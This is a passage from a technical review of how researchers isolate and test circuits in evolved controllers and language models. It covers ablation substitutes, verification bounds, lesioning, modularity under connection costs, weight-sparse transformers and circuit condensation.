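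If the analysis includes the delay and we measure δ by the largest error, each δ is therefore at least 1. Together, the δ terms add at least 2 to the upper limit, and the two possible answers are only 2 apart. Restricting the analysis to the time after the probe avoids this but leaves out the memory that the explanation is supposed to cover. The sampling method needs no such assumption and could still be useful for recurrent networks, though Sun and Toneva tested it only on transformers.

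### What a guarantee would cover

Some of the ambiguity comes from testing circuits on a limited number of inputs. *Formal verification* addresses this by calculating limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. It could prove that the outputs of a full network and its circuit never differ by more than a chosen amount within that range. If the calculation also covers a range of substitute values for the removed parts, the guarantee holds for all of them.

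Such a proof is much stronger than a high score on sampled trials, but it does not cover inputs outside the range. It also does not establish that the circuit is unique or mechanistically faithful, because two different circuits can both satisfy it. For example, the recurrent network and feedforward chain that He and colleagues constructed agree exactly at their chosen delay, so both would pass any verification of outputs at that delay.

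An analyst could instead prove that the search would return the same circuit if a few of the trials changed. This guarantee would help with the instability in Pythia. But a search that broke every tie by choosing the lowest-numbered neuron might also be stable, and its choice would be no more likely to be correct.

Verification is harder for recurrent networks because uncertainty can grow at every step. Suppose the single CTRNN neuron with a self-connection of 6 and a bias of −3 has a time constant of 1. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a small difference in state grows at a rate of at most 6 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.5, or 1 per cent per step with a time step of 0.02. Over the 1,000 steps of the comparison task, this bound allows an uncertainty of 0.001 to grow to about 21. The neuron's two stable states are only about 5 apart, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

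A more careful calculation would use the slope at the neuron's actual state. Near either stable state, differences shrink by 1.2 per cent per step, so almost none of the initial uncertainty remains after 1,000 steps. This calculation works only while the whole range of possible states stays on one side of the unstable point at y = 3. If the range includes that point, the neuron could settle in either stable state, and the analyst has to split the range and verify each side separately.

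## What stands in for the removed parts and the environment

Every test of a circuit involves choosing what to substitute for the removed parts or the environment. A proof that covers a range of substitute values still leaves the analyst to choose the range, and even erasing a unit from a wiring diagram substitutes zero for the unit's output.

### A neuron that never changes

Suppose neuron k in a CTRNN is saturated, so its output stays at a constant c. An analyst reading activity traces might delete k because it carries no information about the stimulus. But deleting it would remove the constant input wᵢₖc that each neuron i receives from k.

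The analyst can make up for this by adding wᵢₖc to the bias θᵢ. To see why, define a shifted state zᵢ = yᵢ − wᵢₖc. The CTRNN equation then becomes

τᵢ dzᵢ/dt = −zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼoⱼ + Iᵢ, with oᵢ = σ(zᵢ + θᵢ + wᵢₖc)

where the sum now leaves out k. This is the equation of a network without k whose biases are θᵢ + wᵢₖc, so the smaller network has the same attractors and settles to the same outputs. The outputs also match on the way there if the analyst shifts the starting states by the same amount. Otherwise there is a temporary mismatch, which could send a network with several attractors into the wrong one. Adding wᵢₖc to the input Iᵢ instead of the bias avoids this problem.

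For example, let θᵢ = −3, wᵢₖ = 6 and c = 0.99, with no other input to neuron i. If the analyst keeps k at its constant output c, neuron i settles at σ(5.94 − 3) = 0.95, which is almost fully on. If the analyst sets k to zero, neuron i settles at σ(−3) = 0.05, which is almost fully off.

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin kept this kind of constant when they reduced their foraging agent to a command neuron, inputs, outputs and a single bias. But the correction holds only while k stays saturated. If k switches off during collisions, for example, the reduced network with the new biases is accurate for open driving but wrong for collisions.

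### Zero, mean, resampled and shuffled values

With a constant neuron, the average value and the value from any other run are the same. Suppose instead that k is on (0.99) for half of each run and off (0.01) for the other half. In the full network, neuron i settles at 0.95 while k is on and at 0.05 while k is off. The common substitutes for k's output have these effects:

| Substitute | How the analyst gets it | Output of neuron i |
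|---|---|---|
| Zero | sets k's output to 0 | stays at 0.05 |
| Mean | averages k's output over many runs (here 0.5) | stays at 0.5 |
| Resampled | copies k's output from a run with another input | switches between 0.95 and 0.05, at the other run's times |
| Shuffled | puts k's own values in random order | hovers around 0.5 if neuron i is slow |

Setting neuron i to its mean holds it at a level that it only passes through in the full network. Shuffling its values has nearly the same effect here, because a slow neuron averages its input. With a time constant of 1 and a step of 0.02, the slow neuron's output usually stays between 0.36 and 0.64. Each resampled value is realistic on its own but may not fit the rest of the network. For example, neuron k may be on because a light was to the robot's left in the run the value came from, while the retained neurons are receiving light from the right.

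Mean ablation causes a problem in the Sussex networks because any nonzero signal on a veto link silences the receiving unit. A link that carries a veto 1 per cent of the time has an average of 0.01, so replacing its signal with that average would silence the unit permanently. The average also depends on which runs the analyst records and for how long. C1's unit 2 was active during the approach and inactive during the spin, so its average falls as the recording continues after the robot reaches the centre.

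*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, in language models, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. In recurrent networks, whether it is neutral depends partly on the activation function. In *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 100 units by gradient descent to report a decision after a delay. They ablated a unit by cutting its connections and clamping its state to 0. Their units had outputs between −1 and 1, and activity for positive stimuli was typically close to a mirror image of activity for negative stimuli, so zero was probably near each unit's average. In a CTRNN, an output of zero is an extreme that the sigmoid never reaches. Setting the neuron's state to zero instead makes its output σ(θ), which is 0.05 for a bias of −3 and 0.95 for a bias of 3.

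Another method, *optimal ablation*, replaces the neuron's output with the constant that damages the behaviour least. If even that constant ruins the behaviour, the behaviour depends on variation in the neuron's output.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains that mean and resampled values remove what varies between runs and keep what stays the same, so they suit a different question from zero. For example, two constant motor nodes keep Smith and colleagues' GasNet robot driving forward. They are essential if replaced with zero but dispensable if replaced with their average. Zero is therefore suitable for finding what makes the robot drive and steer, and the average for finding what steers a robot that is already driving. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the score with resampled values as an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone, which makes sense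 if the substitutes still supply whatever the runs have in common.

The substitute also affects the recovered share in two places, because the formula that Arora and colleagues use subtracts the score with every part ablated from both the circuit's score and the full network's. A circuit can therefore score higher with one substitute than with another and still recover a smaller share. Suppose a full controller scores 0.90. With zeros, the circuit scores 0.60 and the fully ablated network 0.10, so the share is 0.50/0.80, or 63 per cent. With averages, the circuit scores 0.74, but the fully ablated network drives around well enough to score 0.50, so the share is 0.24/0.40, or 60 per cent.

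### Informational lesioning

Ruppin's group ran into this problem with evolved agents. An earlier analysis had found that how the experimenter disrupted a lesioned neuron's activity strongly affected both the contributions assigned to neurons and the accuracy of predictions based on them. Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin (2003), in *Controlled analysis of neurocontrollers with informational lesioning*, responded by varying the size of the lesion. They treated a lesion as a noisy channel, which in information theory is a link that corrupts some of what passes through it.

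An experimenter can make a lesion as small as they like by randomly flipping a neuron's output on fewer steps. A neuron that is on half the time can transmit one bit per step. Flipping its output on half of the steps lets none of that information through, flipping it on 10 per cent leaves 0.53 bits, and flipping it on 1 per cent leaves 0.92.

Keinan and colleagues found that smaller lesions allowed more accurate predictions of the agent's performance. As the lesions shrank, each neuron's contribution approached a limiting value, which they took to reflect its importance in the intact network. Very small lesions could also reveal a neuron's long-term effects, probably because the agent keeps working long enough for them to appear.

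Using small lesions is a good answer to the objection that ablation studies mostly describe broken networks, but it makes backups hard to see. Take the network that needs part C and at least one of A and B, and suppose a small lesion makes a part fail on a random 5 per cent of steps. Lesioning C lowers the score by 5 per cent. Lesioning both A and B lowers it by only 0.25 per cent, because the network fails only when both parts fail on the same step. Completely ablating C, however, does as much damage as completely ablating both A and B. Small lesions are therefore suited to studying how the intact network runs, but an analyst who wants the circuit to include every backup would do better with large ones.

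### How far the scores move

The largest comparisons of substitutes come from transformers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested several circuits, including one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. That circuit completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. Wang and colleagues replaced whole components with averages and found that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Replacing individual connections instead gave a median score well above 100 per cent for the same circuit. Resampled values gave systematically lower scores than averages, and calculating the averages from more texts steadily raised the score.

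The substitute can also change how many connections seem to matter. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) searched GPT-2 small for connections whose removal would make it produce less toxic text. The search removed 12 of 11,611 connections when it substituted zeros and 84 when it substituted averages, with a similar effect. The two searches also weighted toxic text slightly differently, so the substitute may not explain the whole difference.

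Geng and colleagues tested whether the choice of substitute can reverse a comparison between two circuits. They made small and large edits to known circuits without changing their size, then compared the edited versions in pairs. In a task about completing a range of years, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the substitutes were resampled values and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Where zeros gave the wrong ranking, the gap between the two circuits averaged 25.5 percentage points. When they compared the name-completion circuit with edited versions of itself, however, zeros gave the wrong ranking in only 3.9 per cent of pairs, while averages did so in 33.9 per cent.

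Geng and colleagues then took 100 wrong rankings and restored some of the full model's signals to the removed connections. In 96 cases, at least one restoration made the score rank the better circuit higher, and the correction also held on new inputs. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the places where the removed signals arrive, typically the inputs to a single component. This is strong evidence that the substitutes caused these errors, but it does not show how common such errors are, because they selected clear failures and tried up to 50 restorations on each. They also judged which circuit was better by how well it agreed with the full model when resampled values replaced the rest, so their test of the substitutes itself relied on one kind of substitute.

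Passing a test that replaces the removed parts with their averages is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits this way, using mean ablation, and reports that a stricter test, which draws substitutes from the whole range of training data, was much harder to satisfy. The paper argues that using the less strict test is tolerable, partly because mean ablation produces much more complete circuits than activation patching.

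Sometimes the choice of substitute makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that was given examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and continued the pattern. When the researchers ablated the components that added the extra one, the model returned to ordinary addition in every test case, whether the substitute was zero, an average or a value chosen separately for each example. This agreement is reassuring, and checking for it in an evolved network of ten neurons would take little work.

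### An oscillator tuned to its own noise

A small omission can destroy a behaviour, as in the controllers that Husbands and colleagues evolved with touch sensors. After about 70 generations, the best robot no longer drove in constant circles. Its left wheel stayed at half speed while its right wheel kept switching between half and full speed, so it alternated between straight lines and curves. This widened its path and made its score more reliable.

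Unit 12 controls the right wheel. It receives about 1.0 from unit 8, 0.25 from unit 5 and 0.1 from unit 6, and halves the total to about 0.67. The boundary between half and full speed is also 0.67. Noise moves the output between 0.55 and 0.79, so it keeps crossing the boundary.

An analyst looking for weak links to prune would probably start with the one from unit 6, which supplies only 7 per cent of the input. The reduced network that Husbands and colleagues drew keeps it. The effect of removing it, or the noise, follows from simple arithmetic on their rounded values:

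| Change | Total input | Centre of unit 12's output | Right wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 0.675 | changes between half and full speed |
| Link from unit 6 held at 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.675 | changes between half and full speed |
| Link from unit 6 set to 0 | 1.25 | 0.625 | mostly half speed |
| Noise switched off | 1.35 | 0.675, without variation | stays at one speed |

Unit 12's own noise moves its output by up to 0.05 in either direction. About 55 per cent of that range lies above the boundary with the link in place, compared with only 5 per cent without it. Noise from the other units widens the range, so the wheel would reach full speed more often than this, but the robot would still spend much more of its time going straight.

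Without noise, the output would stay on one side of the boundary, but the values are too coarse to show which. The robot would either circle constantly or drive straight until it hit a wall, and neither is the evolved behaviour.

Unit 8 depends on noise too. It is essentially a generator unit, although its feedback loops run through units 12 and 10. Husbands and colleagues calculated that loops through other units build up activity from noise just as direct self-connections do. Unit 12 therefore helps sustain the signal that drives it. An analyst who holds unit 8 at 1.0 and studies unit 12 alone will reproduce the oscillation but will not explain what keeps unit 8 on.

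### Influences that the diagram leaves out

In a simulated network, the equations specify every way one unit can affect another, so it was safe to delete C1's unit 0, which had no outgoing connections. In hardware, a unit with no outgoing connections could still affect the others.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells users can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This is difficult because a signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the 10 kHz tone takes 0.1 milliseconds per cycle. After 5,000 generations, the best circuit did the task without visible errors. Its wiring had many feedback loops.

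Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells. Separately, he had a program pick cells at random, clamp each one to a constant 0 or 1, and keep the clamp if performance did not fall. He could not clamp the remaining 32 cells without reducing performance. Several of these had no path to the output. The output of one led nowhere, yet clamping that cell severely degraded performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

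The clamping search tested the reduced circuit directly, with the other 68 cells held at constant values. Those cells were still on the chip, so the result does not show that the remaining 32 would work alone. The search also could not be fully automatic, because clamping certain cells in one corner had effects that were individually too small for the program to detect but together caused a noticeable loss of performance. Thompson had to check these clamps by watching the output on an oscilloscope.

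The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. The wiring diagram was identical in both places, so it could not fully explain the behaviour.

### Replaying the inputs or driving the body

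In a closed loop, a simulated controller like the one in Beer's categorisation agent influences itself through its body as well as its wiring, and the wiring diagram doesn't show the route through the body. An analyst can test a circuit by replaying inputs recorded from the full network and comparing the motor outputs, or by letting the circuit drive the body. These two tests may give different results.

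Suppose a robot is h degrees off its target and the full network turns it at −0.5h degrees per second. An analyst records a run in which the robot already faces the target, so h stays at 0 and the robot does not turn. One candidate circuit ignores the sensors and always turns at 1 degree per second. Another turns at −0.5h + 1. On the recorded inputs, both are wrong by 1 degree per second. If the circuits drive the robot, the first has turned it 90 degrees away from the target after 90 seconds. The second settles 2 degrees off, where −0.5h + 1 = 0, because it uses the sensor readings to correct its heading.

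A circuit can also fail on replay but succeed when it controls the robot. If a circuit turns at −h degrees per second and the recording starts 40 degrees off target, its first output is 40 degrees per second, while the full network's was 20. When the circuit drives the robot, it reaches the target sooner. It is sufficient for the behaviour but does not match the full network.

Recorded inputs help a circuit because they come from a run in which the full network corrected every mistake, so the circuit never has to deal with the consequences of its own. Substitutes recorded from the removed neurons may also help during replay, by carrying information about what the full network was about to do. If the circuit drives the body, the robot soon leaves the recorded route, and the substitutes no longer match its location. Replay is still useful for finding when a circuit's output first goes wrong,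 since both networks have received the same inputs up to then.

#### Walking without sensation

Biologists have long run a related test on animals. In a *deafferented* preparation, they remove the sensory signals to part of the nervous system and check whether its motor neurons still produce a rhythm. *Control of rhythmic behavior*, by Hoinville, Schilling and Cruse, reviews what such experiments can establish.

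Deafferented stick insects produce rhythmic activity that partly resembles normal walking, but only when experimenters stimulate the neurons with a drug or an injected current, at levels above those that occur naturally. This stimulation substitutes for the missing sensory input. Hoinville and colleagues conclude that these experiments can't show how much the central circuit and the senses each contribute in an intact animal.

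In some animals, the isolated circuit is close to a full explanation. Lampreys can coordinate swimming without sensory feedback, which only adjusts the pattern. A running cockroach also relies mainly on a central rhythm, because feedback from its legs arrives too late. Stick insects rely much more on sensory signals when they walk slowly or climb. Walknet, a simulated controller for six-legged walking modelled on stick insects, has no central rhythm. Each leg has its own controller that switches between stepping and pushing in response to its sensors, and the gait arises from the controllers' interaction with the body and the ground. Without sensor signals, Walknet would not oscillate, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that it could not produce walking.

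According to Hoinville and colleagues, early work by Beer and others on evolved walking controllers suggested that the central rhythm dominates at high speeds and sensory feedback at low speeds. A circuit taken from such a controller might therefore pass an isolation test at one speed and fail it at another.

#### Shuffled sensors and weights in a maze

*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* tested its evolved networks with the robot moving freely. The robot had to visit four rewards in a maze, returning home after each, and avoid repeating a route. It earned one point for each new reward and up to one more in total for returning home, and it lost 0.2 for each repeat. The maximum score was 5. The researchers ran their shuffling tests on the best network from each of five evolutionary runs, using a new random order at every time step.

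The last column below is a recalculation. It treats the lowest score, 2.84, as the score of a network with nothing working, and gives the share of the remaining 0.81 points that each network keeps:

| What the researchers shuffled | Average score | Share kept above 2.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 100% |
| Accelerometer | 3.49 | 80% |
| Distance sensors | 3.29 | 56% |
| Camera | 3.21 | 46% |
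| Recurrent weights | 2.95 | 14% |
| Input weights | 2.93 | 11% |
| Output weights | 2.84 | 0% |

Shuffling the camera image lowers the raw score by only 12 per cent, which fits the paper's view that no one type of sensor was critical. But it removes more than half of the network's contribution, measured as the score above the lowest score. The effect missed the paper's strict threshold for significance (p < 0.0017), but the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (3.04 to 3.38 with shuffling, 3.51 to 3.79 without), so the camera probably did matter. Shuffling the pixels also leaves the average brightness unchanged, so a network could still have used that.

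The lowest score is high because the robot can do much of the maze task without the network. A built-in routine steered it away from nearby obstacles, and doors closed behind it so it could not turn back. The robot still collected rewards with its output weights randomly shuffled at every step.

A rough calculation suggests that the score is also a poor measure of memory. During evolution, the best robots eventually finished in fewer than 3,500 of the 5,000 steps allowed, so there is time for at least five trips. A robot that chose among the four routes at random and completed five trips would find 3.05 different rewards on average and make 1.95 repeats, for a score of 3.05 + 1 − 0.39 = 3.66, which is almost exactly the score of the intact networks. It would score about 3.2 with three trips and 2.7 with two.

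The evolved robots did not choose at random, since each had its own preferred order of routes. But shuffling the weights could have lowered the score to about 2.9 by slowing the robots down, without affecting any memory of where they had been, and the trials with shuffled weights did last almost until the time limit. Counting completed trips separately from repeated routes would show whether shuffling had damaged the robots' driving or their memory.

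## Whether networks can be evolved or trained to separate into circuits

A circuit can fail in isolation because of how the analyst isolated it, or because the network has no smaller part that can produce the behavior. In the first case, the circuit might fail only because the analyst set a saturated neuron to zero. An example of the second case is a pair of CTRNN neurons that produce a rhythm by exciting and inhibiting each other. A single CTRNN neuron with constant input can only move steadily towards a fixed point, so neither neuron can oscillate if the other is replaced by a constant. Replaying the missing neuron's recorded output would restore the rhythm, but only because the recording already contains it.

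In a ten-neuron network, an analyst could test every subset of neurons, replacing the others with the best possible constants. If every smaller subset failed, the cause would be the network rather than the isolation method. Larger networks have too many subsets for this, but researchers have tried to produce networks that should separate into circuits, by changing either what evolution selects for or how training works. If the same isolation method works on these networks and fails on ordinary ones, the failure is probably due to the ordinary networks rather than the method.

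### Measuring modularity

A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. The usual measure is

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here m is the total number of connections, L_c is the number inside cluster c, and d_c is the number of connection ends attached to nodes in c. The second term is the share of connections that would fall inside the cluster if all the connection ends were paired at random. A program searches for the division into clusters that gives the highest Q.

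For example, a network could have two clusters of five neurons. Each neuron connects to every other neuron in its cluster, which makes 20 connections per cluster, and one connection runs from each cluster to the other. Then m is 42, each L_c is 20 and each d_c is 42, so Q = 2 × (20/42 − 1/4) = 0.45. Without the two connections between clusters, Q would be 0.50.

This Q is calculated from the number of connections, without their weights. The two links could be strong enough for the clusters to produce a rhythm that neither produces alone, or too weak to matter, and Q would be 0.45 in both cases. A high Q therefore identifies structural modules, but showing that they have separate functions requires other evidence.

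### Charging evolution for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether penalizing connections would make modules evolve. Their networks took the eight pixels of a simulated retina as input and had to decide whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. The task is modular because a network can solve each half separately and then combine the answers.

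Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. In one condition, only the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images counted. In the other, the algorithm also favoured networks with a lower total squared length of connections, but it considered this cost only 25 per cent of the time, so that performance mattered more. The best network from each run gave these results:

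| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would do little to favour modular ones. When they made mutations ten times as likely to remove connections as to add them, the networks did not form modules or even end up with fewer connections. The slight bias towards removal in Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders experiment was therefore unlikely to clean up the network. The Sussex fitness score also did not reward removing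 the vestigial units in C1.

The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed from finding patterns in both halves to finding one in either half, networks that had solved the first task perfectly needed a median of 3 generations to solve the second if they had evolved with a connection cost, and 65 if they had evolved without it.

In some of these networks, the structural modules were clearly functional. If one node always gives the right answer for the left half, the nodes upstream of it must be able to produce that answer alone, because nothing else can affect it in a feedforward network. But most runs with a connection cost had no pair of nodes that always gave the right answers for the left and right halves, one node for each, although the median network answered perfectly. The cost also raised Q on a task that required information from all eight inputs at once, so a higher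 Q does not by itself imply a useful division of labour. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), the same kind of cost also made the modules hierarchical, and without it hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

The argument about upstream nodes fails in recurrent networks. In the example with two clusters of five neurons, each cluster is upstream of the other, so every neuron can eventually influence every other. It may also be wrong to expect separate modules, since the networks Driscoll and colleagues trained used one ring of fixed points for both memory and response.

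### Swimming robots and pruned soft robots

*Modularity and Sparsity* (2016) looked for the same effect in physical robots with recurrent controllers. Ten small robots swam in a tank 3 metres across, with a lamp above the centre, and their fitness was the amount of light they collected. Each controller had two light sensors, six interconnected hidden nodes and two outputs, which set how fast the tail flapped and which way it steered. Evolution set the weight of each of 60 possible connections to −1, 0 or 1.

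Mean fitness doubled over ten generations. The researchers had predicted that modularity (Q) and sparsity (the share of possible connections that are absent) would rise with it, but neither showed a trend. Q averaged 0.085 and sparsity averaged 0.36. For comparison, the paper cites a Q of 0.15 for the nervous system of *C. elegans*.

This does not contradict Clune and colleagues, because the robots' fitness included no connection cost. The experiment also had only 100 controllers in total, compared with 25 million in each of Clune and colleagues' runs. Two findings that the paper counts as strong evidence that sparsity drives modularity are unconvincing. Sparser controllers tended to have a higher Q (r = 0.41), but Clune and colleagues found signs of a similar correlation in random networks that had never undergone selection. Selection also favoured robots with fewer connections to the outputs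 in one generation, but this preference reversed in the next.

A programming error let feedback among the hidden nodes push their values beyond the largest number the robot's processor could store, which made the steering signal swing wildly. The researchers replayed sensor readings from the best robot through a simulated copy of its controller with this feedback removed, and the steering signal then followed the sensors closely. The cut network therefore does not match the full one. It might steer better, but the replay cannot show whether it would. However, a hand-designed network with 4 of the 60 connections and no feedback collected on average nearly twice as much light as the best evolved robot did in its best trial. The task needed very little wiring, yet ten generations of selection for performance did not find such a simple solution.

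In *Merging pruning and neuroevolution*, Nadizar, Medvet and colleagues (2022) evolved controllers for simulated robots made of soft blocks. Some robots had one central controller, and others had controllers distributed among the blocks. During each robot's evaluation, they pruned the controller by removing connections. Fitness was either the robot's speed after pruning or its speed both before and after.

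They compared several pruning rules:

- **Small weights:** remove the connections with the weights closest to zero.
- **Steady signals:** remove the connections whose signals vary least, in some versions adding the average signal to the bias. This is the same correction that preserves the effect of a saturated neuron.
- **Signal size:** remove connections according to the value or magnitude of the signals they carry.
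- **Random choice:** remove connections at random, as a control.

With a suitable rule, the controllers were almost as effective as those evolved without pruning, and they tolerated pruning better. They were not significantly less adaptable to new terrain.

Evolution was, in effect, selecting networks that worked after being pruned in a particular way. The remaining connections are therefore likely to suffice, at least under the pruning rule used during evolution. But there may still be too many of them to understand, and the controller may have worked differently before pruning, since the remaining parts may function differently once the others are removed.

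### Networks bred for their pictures

Another experiment compared networks that produce the same output but were made in different ways. On the website Picbreeder, people choose pictures they like, and the site makes new pictures by mutating the networks that generated the chosen ones. Each picture comes from a *compositional pattern-producing network*, a feedforward network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness or colour.

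*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks from Picbreeder with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. The trained networks matched the pictures but were disorganised inside, and changing their weights altered the pictures incoherently. The paper calls this a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that the network handles one feature of the picture in several unrelated places and mixes features that should be independent. The Picbreeder networks had what the paper calls a *unified factored representation*, in which changing a weight could produce a meaningful variation of the whole picture.

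A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), attributes the difference to what each process favours. People on Picbreeder keep networks whose mutations lead to interesting new pictures, whereas gradient descent only reduces the error on one picture. If this is right, two networks with the same output can differ greatly in how well they separate into parts, depending on their history of selection.

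This comparison does not show that evolved controllers are easy to separate into circuits, because it changes the goal as well as the algorithm. People chose the ancestors of a Picbreeder network for a series of different pictures, with no fixed target, while the trained copy had the final picture as its target from the start. Most evolved controllers have a fixed fitness function, so their goal is more like the copy's. To distinguish the effect of the goal from that of the algorithm, one would have to evolve networks towards a fixed picture by mutation and selection.

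Disorder among single neurons is weaker evidence against separability than it looks, because features that are mixed in single neurons may still be separable along combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron in a Picbreeder network carries the height of a mouth, x, and another the width of the eyes, y. In the trained copy, two neurons might instead carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Strengthening the first would alter both the mouth and the eyes, but an analyst could recover x and y exactly by rotating the axes. Kumar and colleagues discuss rotation in an appendix. The possibility of rotation does not fully answer their findings, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so a rotation that simplifies one layer need not simplify the computation that follows.

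These networks also compute each point of the picture without memory or feedback. A recurrent controller could have neatly factored activity at every moment and still depend on a loop through all its neurons.

### Training language models with few weights

OpenAI's researchers tried to make transformers separable by giving them very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

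They then chose 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a target with all other nodes fixed at their average values. Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) carries the type to the end of the string.

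The researchers tested sufficiency by running each circuit with everything else held at its average, and necessity by ablating the circuit in the otherwise intact model, which severely damaged performance. In the sufficiency test, they rescaled and shifted each circuit's final outputs to improve its score, but were unsure whether this was justified in general. Like Arora and colleagues' test, the necessity test can miss some backups.

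A circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two provided a more convincing test. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The circuits remain connected to the rest of the model. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, and the quotation task uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to other parts. Each circuit can be separated for one task, but its parts may also be used in others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight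 can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

At a fixed size, making a model sparser worsened its predictions, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The extra computation and the limit on scale hardly matter for a controller with ten neurons, which takes little computation to run whatever its wiring. The more important question for such a controller is whether it can still do the task when sparse, and the hand-designed swimming robot suggests that it sometimes can.

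### Condensing a behaviour that already exists

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from a finished language model and trains it to perform one behaviour through fewer connections. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30 per cent, giving their targets signals from a different input instead.
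3. Train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, so that what remains reproduces the original model's outputs.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 0.05 and the model still predicts other text nearly as well. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from a standard search of the unmodified model in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. When he ran the same procedure without training the adapter, the circuits were larger in 29 of the 32. Both runs used the same search and substitutes, so the difference came from changing the network. This is good evidence that a better search alone won't always find a small circuit, because the unmodified network may not contain one that passes the same test.

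On the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied, removing the condensed circuit lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52 (guessing would give 0.50). Removing the same number of randomly chosen connections left it at 0.98. Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 connections, few enough to test every subset, and in 11 of those 19, no smaller subset worked. In the worst case, 3 of a circuit's 12 connections were enough.

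Condensing a circuit did not make its parts independent. Senthil Kumar ablated all pairs of connections in 48 circuits, and in every circuit at least one pair had a joint effect that differed from the sum of the two separate effects. Ruppin's case for ablating several parts at once therefore still applies to very small circuits, although the experiments take much less work in them.

The circuits also depend on the substitute used to train them. When average signals replaced the signals from other inputs, two of the circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero, while another still scored 0.92. Circuits of comparable sparsity from unmodified models were similarly sensitive. A network can thus be separable under one kind of ablation but not another, so it is hard to attribute a circuit's failure to either the method or the network alone.

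### Whether the altered network explains the original

Training changes the network, so a condensed circuit may faithfully explain the new network but not the original. Some of Senthil Kumar's evidence suggests that the condensed circuit is closely related to the original network. In the median case, all of a condensed circuit's connections also appeared in the larger circuit that a search found in the original network, compared with 8 per cent expected by chance. The condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original network on a median of 96.5 per cent of test examples.

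Neither result settles the question. The adapter may have changed what the shared connections do, and training rewarded agreement with the original's outputs. Olah's transcoder also learned to produce the right outputs, but by a different computation.

A test inside GPT-2 small gives a clearer answer. In Wang and colleagues' account of name completion, certain attention heads tell later ones which name to avoid. Senthil Kumar replaced that signal with one from another sentence and checked whether the answer changed as the account predicts:

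| Network | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Condensed circuit | 93.0% |
| Circuit from the original model with similar accuracy | 73.5% |
| Unmodified model | 64.5% |

The explanation fits the condensed network much better than the network it was written for. In the unmodified model, other routes probably carry some of the same information, and condensation removed or weakened them. The condensed circuit also lacks 9 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified, including three of the eight backups. It is a sufficient part of the published mechanism, as Senthil Kumar says, but someone who studied only the condensed model would underestimate the original's redundancy.

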